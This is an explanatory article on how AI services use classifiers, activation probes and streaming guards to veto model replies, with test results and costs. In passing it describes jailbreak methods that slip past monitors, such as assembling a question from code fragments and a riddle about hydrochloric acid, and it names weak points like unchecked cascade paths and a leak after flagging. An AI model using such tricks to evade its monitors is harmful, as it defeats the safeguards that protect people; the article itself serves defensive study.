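# Output vetoes in AI services: how replies are withheld before users see them, and what silence about it costs

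## What an output veto is and where it acts

Many AI chat services run a monitor alongside the large language model that writes the replies. The monitor reads the messages between user and model and can stop a reply before the user sees it. An output veto is a decision by such a monitor, or by any system other than the answering model, not to send the reply as the model wrote it. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic all run such monitors or supply them to businesses that build on their services.

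Most monitors consist of one or more classifiers. A classifier is itself a model, often a smaller one, that scores how likely a text is to fall into a given category, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. A set of written rules, called a policy, defines which content the monitor must stop. Someone at the company, or sometimes the customer, chooses a threshold, the score above which the monitor acts.

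### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a student asks a chat app which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and why. An input check first uses classifiers to score the question against the policy. If a score crosses the threshold, the request ends there. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes this step for Bedrock, the service through which AWS rents out language models. The user gets a message that the AWS customer running the app prepared in advance, and Bedrock discards anything the model produced.

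This question should pass. The model then writes its reply, which goes to the output check, where classifiers score it, sometimes alone and sometimes together with the question. If the scores stay low, the app receives the reply unchanged and shows it to the student; otherwise, the monitor vetoes it. The model has already written the reply by then, and AWS charges the customer for both the vetoed reply and the checking.

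Many services stream replies, showing each part while the model is still writing the rest, so the output check has to run alongside the writing. Agents, which are models that act through other software such as a search engine or a company database, can be checked at more points. Microsoft lets customers scan the instruction an agent is about to send to a tool and whatever the tool sends back. When Microsoft's content filter is down or too slow, the reply goes out unfiltered, and the developer can tell only from an error entry attached to the response.

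### Why anyone checks the reply

A service needs to check the model's reply as well as the user's question, because the question often doesn't contain the harm. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a classifier for model replies, lists conversations that escalate slowly over many turns, role-plays that drift, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safety training) whose purpose shows only once the model starts to answer. An agent also reads web pages and documents that the user didn't write, and any of them may contain a planted instruction. Checking only the question would be quicker, and the survey *SoK* (2025) points out that output checks can add more delay than other safeguards because they have to wait for the model.

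*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) gives an example in which the attacker sends the model code containing several small functions. Each function returns one fragment of a question, such as "how", "to" or "synthesize", and the attacker tells the model to assemble the fragments and answer. No fragment means much by itself, and the harmful question doesn't exist as a sentence until the model writes it, so an input check has very little to find.

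A monitor that reads the reply can also avoid blocking harmless ones. *Safe responses matter* (2026) shows cases in which one monitor, LoD, blocked harmless replies to harmless questions, while another, OutGuard, judged the actual reply and let it through. These are examples selected for the paper, so they don't show how often this happens.

Some designs check the reply only when the question's score leaves doubt. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) examines one that blocks the request if the question scores at or above an upper limit, sends the reply unchecked if the question scores below a lower limit, and checks the reply if the score falls in between. With limits of 0.30 and 0.90, 79 of the 774 replies in which the model had answered fell into the middle band. The gate would have stopped 481 based on the question alone, and 214 would have gone out unchecked. This saves a lot of checking,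 but it skips the output check when the question looks innocent, which is the situation the fragment trick exploits.

Output checks can also miss harmful replies whose meaning depends on the request. In another of the Anthropic team's examples, the attacker poses a riddle about how to capture "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", and the model answers in the same terms. The reply describes making hydrochloric acid, but it reads as whimsy without the riddle. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a classifier that scores the reply together with the request. People hunting for weaknesses found 13 serious ones in 695,000 queries to the older system, which used separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, roughly half the rate. But two is a small number, and the new classifier was also a bigger model than the old output classifier, so the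 added context may not explain all of the improvement.

Disguising a request also gives the attacker less accurate answers. The same team tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions under two attacks that scatter the request and scramble the output. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The gap between the two results worried the team because it suggests that a cleverer disguise could reduce accuracy less.

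### A veto is not a refusal

In a refusal, the answering model itself declines the request because of its training. Microsoft's classroom exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* contrasts this with content filtering. When a user asks for help planning the getaway from a bank robbery, the content filter may return an error. If the request is for an offensive joke about Scotsmen, the filter may let the exchange through while the model declines on its own.

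The labels that developers see blur the difference between a veto and a model's own refusal, so an outsider's count of refusals may include vetoes. Anthropic's API, through which other companies' programs reach its models, labels both a classifier's block and the model's own decline "refusal", though a separate field names the kind of classifier that acted. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, which documents the testing tool of Britain's AI Security Institute, labels a classifier's block "content_filter" instead.

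Developers want both for two main reasons. The first is speed of repair. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote their policy as plain-language lists of permitted and forbidden content, had a model generate examples from the lists, and trained classifiers on the examples. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the lists and train a new classifier without changing the large answering model. AWS updates the models behind its monitors without customers having to act. It also advises customers to keep testing, which makes sense because a service can start behaving differently even when the answering model hasn't changed.

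The second reason is that the monitor can still block a reply after the model has failed to refuse. Once someone has talked a model into answering, its training offers no further protection for that reply. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) puts the output check last in the chain because, according to the paper, it can block a reply even when an attack has already influenced the agent. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, a model on its own refused 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts, and the same kind of attempts failed over 95% of the time once classifiers guarded the model. Those are a company's results on attacks that it generated itself, and they cover input and output classifiers together, so they give little indication of how much the output check contributes.

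Refusals are still worth keeping, partly because the monitor's policy is usually narrow. The classifiers in that last test checked for chemical-weapons information, not jokes. A model that declines can also explain why, or help with the harmless part of a request, while a classifier only produces a score. OpenAI describes its protection against cyber abuse as layered, with trained refusals first, then classifiers, then detection outside the live conversation.

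### What can happen to the reply

A score above the threshold doesn't dictate what comes next. Services choose among several outcomes:

- Block: the user gets none of the reply. Under Google's *Safety settings*, a filtered reply from the Gemini API produces an error and no text.
- Cut off: the user has read the beginning when the text stops. Microsoft streams a reply in segments until one of them trips the filter.
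- Replace: the user gets a stock message where the reply would have been, as on Amazon Bedrock.
- Fall back: the service hands the request to another, usually less capable, model. In an example from Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, Claude Fable 5's classifiers stop a request and Claude Opus 4.8 answers it.
- Weaken: the user gets a reply that the service has deliberately made less useful. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its documentation described limits of this kind on requests about building frontier AI models, in a passage that Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes.
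- Deliver and log: the user gets the reply unchanged and the monitor records what it found. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* offers this as a way to test a filter before switching it on.

The last of these is not a veto, since the reply arrives intact. Weakening is a borderline case, because if the limits act while the model is writing, there may never have been a full-strength reply to withhold. A fallback that begins before the first model has written anything is borderline for the same reason, though the effect on the user is much the same. Vetoes can also be partial. For example, AWS lets a customer mask personal details, so that a tag replaces someone's name and the rest of the reply goes through.

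### How much the user learns

Whoever runs the monitor also decides how much to disclose, and that choice is mostly independent of the outcome. Notice is a message telling the user or the developer that the monitor acted. Silent withholding means dropping, replacing or weakening a reply without notice. Fable 5's limits on frontier AI work were silent at first. Anthropic later announced a visible fallback in a statement that the blogger Zvi reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Withholding can also be silent because the notice is still being rolled out. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a period when the service was already rerouting some requests away from the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, but only an early test version of the Codex command-line program told users so. OpenAI expected the other versions to add the notice within days.

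A service can also announce the veto without explaining it. In September 2025, Anthropic's API ended a vetoed stream with the label "refusal" and no message, and developers had to write their own. Some users of OpenAI's products see "This content can't be shown". Google's *Safety and content filters* lists reason codes for rejected prompts, including "unspecified" and "other".

An explained veto comes with a reason. Anthropic's API now returns the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a sentence in plain English, but both fields are empty when no named category fits. In the Claude apps, Anthropic tells users which model took over after a fallback from Fable 5.

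A developer may receive the category and the explanation and pass neither on to the user. On Bedrock, the customer writes the stock message, which could easily read like the model's own apology. Users will probably notice a reply that stops halfway through a sentence, but a weakened reply just looks mediocre.

### Two ways to be wrong

A monitor makes a false positive when it stops a harmless request or reply, and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. The riddle about winter's breath is a false negative if it works. A developer described a false positive in a Microsoft forum post, *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*. The developer wanted a French chatbot to ask users whether they preferred the formal or the informal word for "you", and the filter reported sexual content of medium severity. That is one person's account, but companies expect such errors. Before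 releasing its Astra model, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful replies but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a chemistry lesson scores 0.7 and a disguised recipe for a poison scores 0.6, which can happen because harmful and harmless replies on the same subject share much of their vocabulary. With a threshold of 0.5 the monitor stops both, with 0.8 it delivers both, and with 0.65 it stops the lesson and delivers the recipe. No threshold delivers the lesson and stops the recipe, and there will be many such pairs across millions of exchanges. Fixing this requires a classifier that scores the recipe higher than the lesson.

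Two common measures of a monitor's wrongful stops can give very different impressions of the same monitor. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the monitor stops, while precision is the share of stopped exchanges that broke the policy. Suppose that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful (the numbers are invented), and a monitor stops 90 of those along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. That 0.1% is about 1,000 exchanges, so only 90 of the roughly 1,090 stopped exchanges broke the policy, a precision of about 8%.

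Some users run into these errors far more often than others because their ordinary work is close to what the policy forbids. Companies therefore grant exemptions, which give vetted users standing permission to work without some or all of the vetoes. Microsoft lets only approved customers switch its filters off entirely, and OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for people in cybersecurity. An override is narrower, since an authorised person or body looks at one veto and sets it aside.

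## How the monitor decides whether a reply breaks the policy

A classifier has to turn a written policy into a number for each reply. Some developers train the classifier on examples of what the policy allows and forbids. Others build a model that can read any policy, and give it the policy's text along with each reply. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples, and its papers describe the process at length but omit some details for security.

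### From rules to a trained classifier

The method dates from early 2025, when Sharma and colleagues introduced Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is the policy, and the team published the one for a classifier that guards against chemical weapons. Its forbidden list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly, as well as evading the controls on buying them. The permitted list is far longer. It includes school chemistry, soap, fireworks and cooking, but also phishing scams, counterfeit money and planning an assassination. The classifier has to let these through because it is meant to catch only chemical weapons, and other safeguards cover other crimes. The team considers the permitted list essential for keeping false positives down.

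The team then used a language model to turn the lists into examples. This "helpful-only" model, one not trained to decline harmful requests, wrote questions on every item and both harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. The team multiplied the remaining examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. It also added ordinary harmless text from contractors, and used no customers' conversations for this.

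Two models learned from these examples, an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier estimates after every token (a word or part of a word) whether the complete reply will be harmful, so a service can stop a reply before it is finished.

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds by testing many pairs, one threshold for each classifier, and keeping the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding preset limits on false positives. One limit was 5% of single questions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Within the same limits, the classifiers caught more jailbreaks when the team used a bigger model, more training examples or more kinds of rewriting.

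### What the first tests found

Anthropic first tested the idea by inviting 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 took an active part. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a field. The test used ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Usage logs suggest that participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, give or take a couple of thousand. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak. No jailbreak in the 113 reports it received produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

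But nobody could have sold this system, since it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A monitor that blocks so much will stop many attacks even if it is bad at telling them apart from harmless requests.

The next version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer permitted list and new thresholds. This time the team generated its own attacks, 10,000 jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. Some used techniques that the team had kept out of the training data. The classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the method. An attack counted as a success if the reply covered at least a quarter of the harmful topics that an unguarded model would have covered, so an attack that drew out one useful detail could still count as a failure.

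In a smaller experiment from the same paper, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the human attackers' prompts against different set-ups. An ordinary safety-trained model gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. Adding an input classifier cut that to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the few harmful answers that got past the input classifier. The 14% figure is low because many attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that even a model without safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time.

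Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They took 1,000 real exchanges, averaging about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, and priced the classifiers' extra processing at Anthropic's list prices, assuming an efficient set-up. The percentage would be different for a service whose users ask short questions and get long answers.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened the system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that 339 people got past at least one question, with about 3,700 hours of work between them. The classifiers held for five days, and then four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be universal. The 4.4% success rate for machine-made attacks was evidently a poor guide to what a few determined people could do.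 The test favoured attackers in some ways, because they got immediate feedback from an automatic grader and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, but real attackers aren't limited to a week.

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it thinks a novice would need many correct answers to build a weapon and couldn't check any of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation. They assume that a novice using an unguarded model has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the prototype, that chance drops to 77% if the novice does as well as the best tester did. The chance of completing 50 steps then falls from about 8% to about two in a million. Most of that drop comes from assuming that the steps are independent and that the novice gets only one attempt at each. The team acknowledges that a person can often see that a step has failed and ask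 again. That would raise the odds considerably.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Because weaknesses remained, Cunningham and colleagues turned to an "exchange classifier", which scores the request and reply together. Testers found fewer serious weaknesses per query in it, and finding them took longer. Against the old pair of classifiers, testers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight test questions, in an average of 27 hours by their own count. Against the exchange classifier, they found one, which took 100 hours. But compute use rose by half because a larger model now had to read every reply.

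Most exchanges are plainly harmless, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. The team's next design was a cascade, in which a model about a third of the size scores everything and passes roughly 10% of the traffic to the stronger classifier, which makes the decision. The small model can raise many false alarms, because each one only uses some extra compute and the user never notices. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to passing a request up to a manager instead of turning it down.

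Suppose the strong classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. The small model uses a third of a unit on every exchange, and the strong one adds an average of 0.1 because it sees a tenth of them, so the total is about 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger saving, a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier, but a newer and more efficient second-stage classifier alone accounts for a factor of 3.

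A cascade has a weak point because the strong classifier never checks what the small model lets through. The team set the small model's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier tests, but it couldn't tune the threshold for attacks that nobody had tried yet.

OpenAI also checks in stages. Cunningham and colleagues quote the safety document for GPT-5, which describes a fast classifier that detects only whether a text is about biology and, if it is, triggers a more compute-intensive check. Anthropic's small model checks for signs of a jailbreak instead. A topic filter like OpenAI's presumably sends most of a working biologist's questions to the second stage. This uses more compute but doesn't block anything by itself.

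### Reading the model's own activations

The most original part of the system hardly needs a separate model at all. While a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Normally the model uses them and discards them. A linear probe takes those numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

Here ψₜ stands for the activations at token t, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. A score z above zero corresponds to a probability of harm above 50%.

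The probe adds very little computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. For the version of Google's open model Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), Cunningham and colleagues put the probe's added computation at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

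Scores for single tokens are jumpy, however. An innocent word can set off a high score, and a monitor that reacted to every spike would block a great deal of harmless text. In training, the team therefore averages each score with the 15 before it:

sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one word scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2 each. The average is about −1.4, so the probe doesn't flag the text. If the text has turned harmful, the following words will also score high and raise the average. Windows of around 16 tokens worked better than shorter or much longer ones. In live use, the team switches to a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system then has to store only one number.

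The training labels cause another difficulty, since each label covers a whole exchange. Two replies can share the same harmless opening, after which one turns into instructions for a weapon and the other into safety advice. Ordinary training would push the probe towards "harmful" for that opening in one case and towards "harmless" in the other, and it would settle on 50% for a passage with nothing wrong in it. The team's solution is to give each token's error a weight that depends on its smoothed score:

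wₜ = exp(sₜ/τ) / Σ exp(sᵤ/τ)

Loss = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(sₜ))

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and σ turns a score into a probability. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard penalty that grows as the probe assigns more probability to the wrong label. Both sums run from the sixteenth token of the exchange to the last. The temperature τ controls how much more weight high scores get than low ones, and the team set it to 1.

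With that setting, a token with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. In a harmful exchange, scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss, as long as the probe scores the harmful part high. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm dominates the loss, which suits a monitor that may end a reply on a single alarm. Each trick reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them reduced it further.

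Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with ordinary classifiers by replaying about 7,000 attack conversations from earlier human testing. A probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly as few as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the ordinary classifiers did. Combining a probe with a classifier gave the best results, apparently because they make different mistakes.

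Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal states than its words. That may be right, but replaying old attacks can't show it, because nobody was trying to fool the probe when they wrote them. The comparison was also lenient in counting an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the reply at any point, even after the harmful part had appeared.

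### The complete system and its results

The finished system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The final score depends on both the probe and the classifier, even though the classifier is the stronger model. If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −2, the final score is 0.75, and whether the reply goes out depends on the threshold.

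Cunningham and colleagues give figures for each of their four designs. A serious weakness here means an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Compute (old pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses | Test queries | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
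| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The headline figure is a 40-fold saving in compute relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the old pair of classifiers, the saving is about 29-fold. Anthropic says the finished system needs roughly 1% of the compute used for Claude Opus 4.0's traffic. Compute is therefore no longer much of a reason to leave a monitor out, at least for a company that runs its own models. A business that rents a model through an API normally can't see the model's activations, so it can't build such a probe.

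The evidence on robustness is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the finished system and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours. If the system were exactly as weak as the old pair of classifiers, testers would find 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The result therefore favours the new system but could still be luck. The counts are far too small to tell whether the exchange classifier or the finished system is more robust. For the later rounds, Anthropic also replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave the testers sample questions with the grading rubrics. These changes should have helped the attackers, so the real improvement may be larger than the table suggests.

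Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the finished system during these tests. The bounty programme hadn't found one for the two-stage cascade either, but outside experts did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. It seems safer to treat the result as evidence that an attack now takes more effort, rather than as proof that no universal jailbreak exists.

Attackers may not need to fool the classifier. During tests of the 2025 prototype, an error in the surrounding software let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply, and Sharma and colleagues at first mistook the result for a universal jailbreak. All of these tests concern weapons of mass destruction, where the policy is narrow and most harmless traffic is unrelated to it. They give little idea of how the same design would perform on harassment or medical advice, where ordinary users and rule-breakers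 discuss much the same things.

### Monitors that read the policy each time

A trained classifier needs retraining whenever its policy changes. Some newer monitors avoid this by taking the full text of the policy as input along with the content. *PAM* (2025), a paper on training moderation filters, calls these monitors policy reasoning models. They give a decision along with their reasoning. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI released the smaller one in October 2025, and anyone can download it.

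*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a search for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to steer the model that reads it, among texts in which people gave their opinions. The researchers used Qwen3Guard, a monitor from September 2025 with nine fixed categories, among other tools. None of the nine was prompt injection, so they counted how often it chose the nearest one, "Jailbreak". With gpt-oss-safeguard, they could write a prompt that told it to look for prompt injections.

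*Shieldstral* (2026) presents a smaller monitor of this kind, with 3 billion parameters, built on a model from the French company Mistral. Its users phrase the policy as a yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?". The model doesn't write out any reasoning. It computes one raw score for the word "yes" and another for "no", and a formula turns these into a single number between 0 and 1:

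s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If s is above 0.5, the content breaks the policy.

Such a monitor has to tell one kind of harm from another, which a model that has only learned to spot unpleasant text can't do. The Shieldstral team therefore trained its model on the same texts paired with different questions. For example, a description of a kidnapping should get a "no" when the question is about deliberate physical harm, even though the text is clearly harmful. To check whether this skill carried over to new policies, the team built a test with 52 narrow categories, organised differently from the training data, and had different language models write the texts. Shieldstral reached an F1 score of 91.3%. F1 combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of harmful texts that a monitor catches. It reaches 100% only if both do, and is calculated as 2PR/(P+R).

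The test is easier than applying real company policies in at least one respect, because the team designed its categories not to overlap, while company policies do. Company policies also tend to have many exceptions. Anthropic's list on chemical weapons, for example, includes dozens of permitted topics, which would be hard to fit into a single yes/no question.

A monitor that reads the policy each time suits a business with many customers, because each customer can supply its own rules. The Shieldstral team points out that content that is fine in a tool for security researchers could be deeply harmful on a mental health platform. Changes to the rules also take effect at once, including badly worded ones. However, the monitor has to process the policy again for every decision, which takes compute, and monitors that write out their reasoning need even more.

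In a related comparison from early 2025, Sharma and colleagues tested their trained classifiers against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they gave instructions for spotting forbidden content. They tried Sonnet with and without room to reason, and in one version added 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks than any version of Sonnet, blocked fewer harmless conversations and cost less. Sonnet was larger than the Haiku model behind the classifiers, which explains some of the difference in cost. It also had no special training in applying policies, so the result doesn't settle how gpt-oss-safeguard would compare. Outsiders can't easily find out, because Anthropic hasn't released the weights needed to run its classifiers.

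### How accurate the open monitors are

Researchers usually compare downloadable monitors, or "guards", on public benchmarks, which are sets of replies that people or models have labelled safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 2.0* collects results on six English benchmarks, partly from other developers' reports.

| Guard | Parameters | Policy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | fixed | 83.6 |
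| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | fixed | 83.6 |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | supplied by the user | 82.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | supplied by the user | 80.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 billion | supplied by the user | 80.2 |

Google's older ShieldGemma, from 2024, averages 65.6 despite having 27 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. Shieldstral can read a policy and still scores within about a point of the leaders, so that ability doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much.

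HaloGuard's own score is somewhat suspect. Its makers chose its thresholds on the same benchmarks, although the average fell only to 83.3 when they chose them on one half of each set and tested on the other. More seriously, they based new training examples on the guard's mistakes on these benchmarks. They filtered out copies and near-copies of the test items, but the training still targeted the kinds of cases in the test. HaloGuard leads on two of the six sets and trails the best rival on the other four. On one of them, WildGuardTest, it misses 30% of the harmful replies.

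Across all six benchmark sets, the guard misses 19.5% of harmful replies and stops 14.3% of harmless ones. Anthropic tuned its classifiers to stop about 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, but the two results are hardly comparable. Many of the harmless benchmark replies answer questions that sound dangerous, so a guard would do better on everyday traffic. Even so, a service that stopped close to one in seven harmless replies would quickly lose its users.

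A good average score can also hide a guard's failure to judge the reply itself. The HaloGuard team built 332 pairs of replies, each with one harmful and one safe reply to the same prompt. An early version of the guard stopped the harmful reply and passed the safe one in only 13.9% of the pairs. It stopped both in 45.8% and passed both in 40.4%, so it was mostly judging the prompt, as an input check does. In almost all of its harmful training examples, the harm began with the first word, so the guard had little need to read further. This version still averaged 72.8 on the six benchmarks, higher than several well-known guards. The average rose to 83.6 after the team retrained a copy of the guard on pairs of this kind and then averaged the copy's weights with those of the original. Retraining alone wasn't enough, since in an earlier round the retrained copy scored only 69.1 on the benchmarks.

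A monitor that is accurate in English can be less accurate in other languages. A separate version of HaloGuard for 17 languages misses 4.6% of harmful replies in English and 22.2% in Hindi.

The benchmarks contain many errors. The HaloGuard team reviewed 3,107 mistakes by an intermediate version of its guard and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences between its own policy and the benchmark's (some mistakes were assigned more than one cause). The team was judging its own model, so it had a reason to blame the benchmarks, but *OpenGuardrails* (2025) also reports that two widely used sets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation data, are labeled by inconsistent criteria, which makes comparisons unreliable.

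Scores for gpt-oss-safeguard can differ widely between papers, even on the same dataset. On SafeRLHF, the smaller version scores 0.93 in one paper and 63.8 out of 100 in the other, although its average of 0.81 over seven benchmarks in *PAM* is close to the 80.9 in HaloGuard's table. The two papers may have used different measures or different parts of the data. The wording of the policy could also matter, because a monitor that follows whatever rules it receives will lose points whenever those rules differ from the ones used to label the data, even if it applies them perfectly.

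## Checking a reply while it is being written

Most of the open monitors compared above score a finished reply. By then, a service that streams its replies has already shown the user nearly all of the text. The service can avoid this by holding the whole reply until the monitor has scored it, or by releasing the reply in chunks as the monitor clears them. It can also show the text immediately and remove it if the monitor later flags it.

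### How long the user waits

Suppose a model writes an 800-token reply at 80 tokens a second. If the service holds the whole reply until it has checked it, the user waits 10 seconds to see any text. If it checks and releases the reply in chunks of 50 tokens, the first chunk appears after about 0.6 seconds and another follows every 0.6 seconds. If it shows text as the model writes it, there is practically no wait. Checking adds a little time to the first two waits.

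The last words arrive after about 10 seconds in every case, so chunking barely slows the reply. It doesn't delay the reader much either, since 800 tokens of English is roughly 600 words, which most people need over two minutes to read. The main drawback is that the text arrives in bursts. Smaller chunks would look smoother, but if the monitor checks each chunk separately, it would have less text to base each decision on.

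All this assumes a fast monitor. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) timed a monitor that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. It took about 10 seconds per verdict, as long as the model in the example needs for the entire reply. Na's own monitor, ResponseGuard, generates no text and took 68 milliseconds. If a service checked a 30-sentence reply after every sentence, the reasoning monitor would need about five minutes and ResponseGuard about two seconds.

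Published speeds can mislead, though. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that its guard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token, but that figure is the time for one step divided by the 64 replies the guard checks in parallel. Each step takes 23.7 milliseconds, so the guard checks about 42 tokens a second of any one reply. If a model wrote 80 tokens a second, the check on the 800-token reply would finish about 9 seconds after the model did, unless the guard scored several tokens per step.

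### Stopping too early and stopping too late

Streaming adds two errors to the ordinary false positives and false negatives. The monitor may stop a reply because of its opening when the rest would have been harmless, or stop it only after the user has seen harmful text. The HaloGuard paper gives the example of an opening like "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Waiting for more words makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

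A service that holds the whole reply avoids both errors, because the monitor reads the ending before it judges. With chunking, the monitor checks each chunk before the user sees it, but both errors can still occur because a chunk can look harmless until the next one arrives. The Qwen3Guard monitors give a rough idea of how much worse a monitor performs when it judges without the ending. The 8-billion-parameter version that reads finished replies averages an F1 of 83.6 on the six benchmarks from the previous section, while the streaming version of the same size averages 80.4.

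The HaloGuard team trained its guard when to stop a reply by marking the onset in each harmful training reply, meaning the first character of the passage that makes it harmful. Tokens before the onset count as harmless and tokens after it as harmful. When a reply turns harmful partway through, training weights mistakes within 16 tokens of the onset three to five times as heavily as other mistakes, because those tokens determine when the guard stops the reply.

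The English guard stops a reply if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. Suppose five tokens score 0.20, 0.85, 0.30, 0.72 and 0.74. The guard does not stop at the 0.85, because that score is below 0.975 and the token before it scored below 0.70. It stops at the fifth token, which is the second in a row to score at least 0.70. A rule that needed a long run of high scores would do well on benchmarks, where harmful replies tend to be long, but could never catch a harmful answer of one or two tokens. The team's multilingual guard has this weakness because it needs three high scores in a row.

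A check can stop a reply too early. The early version of HaloGuard mostly judged the prompt, and in replies that turned harmful partway through, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. In a later version, 37.4% of the false alarms on the benchmarks still came within the first three tokens, when there was hardly any reply to judge.

Retraining on matched pairs made the guard better at catching harm that starts partway through a reply, but averaging the old and new weights undid much of that improvement. In an earlier round of this work, the retrained guard scored 72.6% on the team's measure of catching such harm, while an equal average of its weights and the original's scored 47.6%. The averaged guard did better on the ordinary benchmarks, with an average F1 of 81.0 against 76.3. As the team points out, a service whose main aim is to cut harmful replies short might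 reasonably choose the retrained guard without averaging.

Even when a guard stops a harmful reply, the user sees whatever the model wrote between the start of the harmful text and the alarm. For the most dangerous subjects, the HaloGuard team advises services to hold back a short stretch of text before displaying it. If a model writes 80 tokens a second, a 20-token buffer would delay the display by a quarter of a second, and the user would see no harmful text as long as the guard raised the alarm within 20 tokens of its start.

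### Forecasting where the reply is heading

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes StreamGuard, a monitor meant to stop harmful replies before the harm appears. It reads an unfinished reply and estimates how harmful the rest is likely to be. A monitor that checks for harm already in the text may rate "To build a bomb, first you must" as safe because it contains no instructions. StreamGuard should give it a high score because most ways of finishing the sentence are harmful.

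To produce the training data, the team took unfinished replies and had four language models write four continuations of each. An existing monitor, Qwen3Guard, then scored all 16 completed replies between 0 and 1. The target for the unfinished reply is the average:

v = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₆) / 16

Here h₁ to h₁₆ are the harm scores. If 14 continuations scored 1 and two scored 0, the target would be 0.875. An opening like "The" gets a low target, since most replies that start that way are harmless. The sampling happens only in training. In live use, StreamGuard reads the text once and scores it in under 10 milliseconds, fast enough to keep up with the model in the example.

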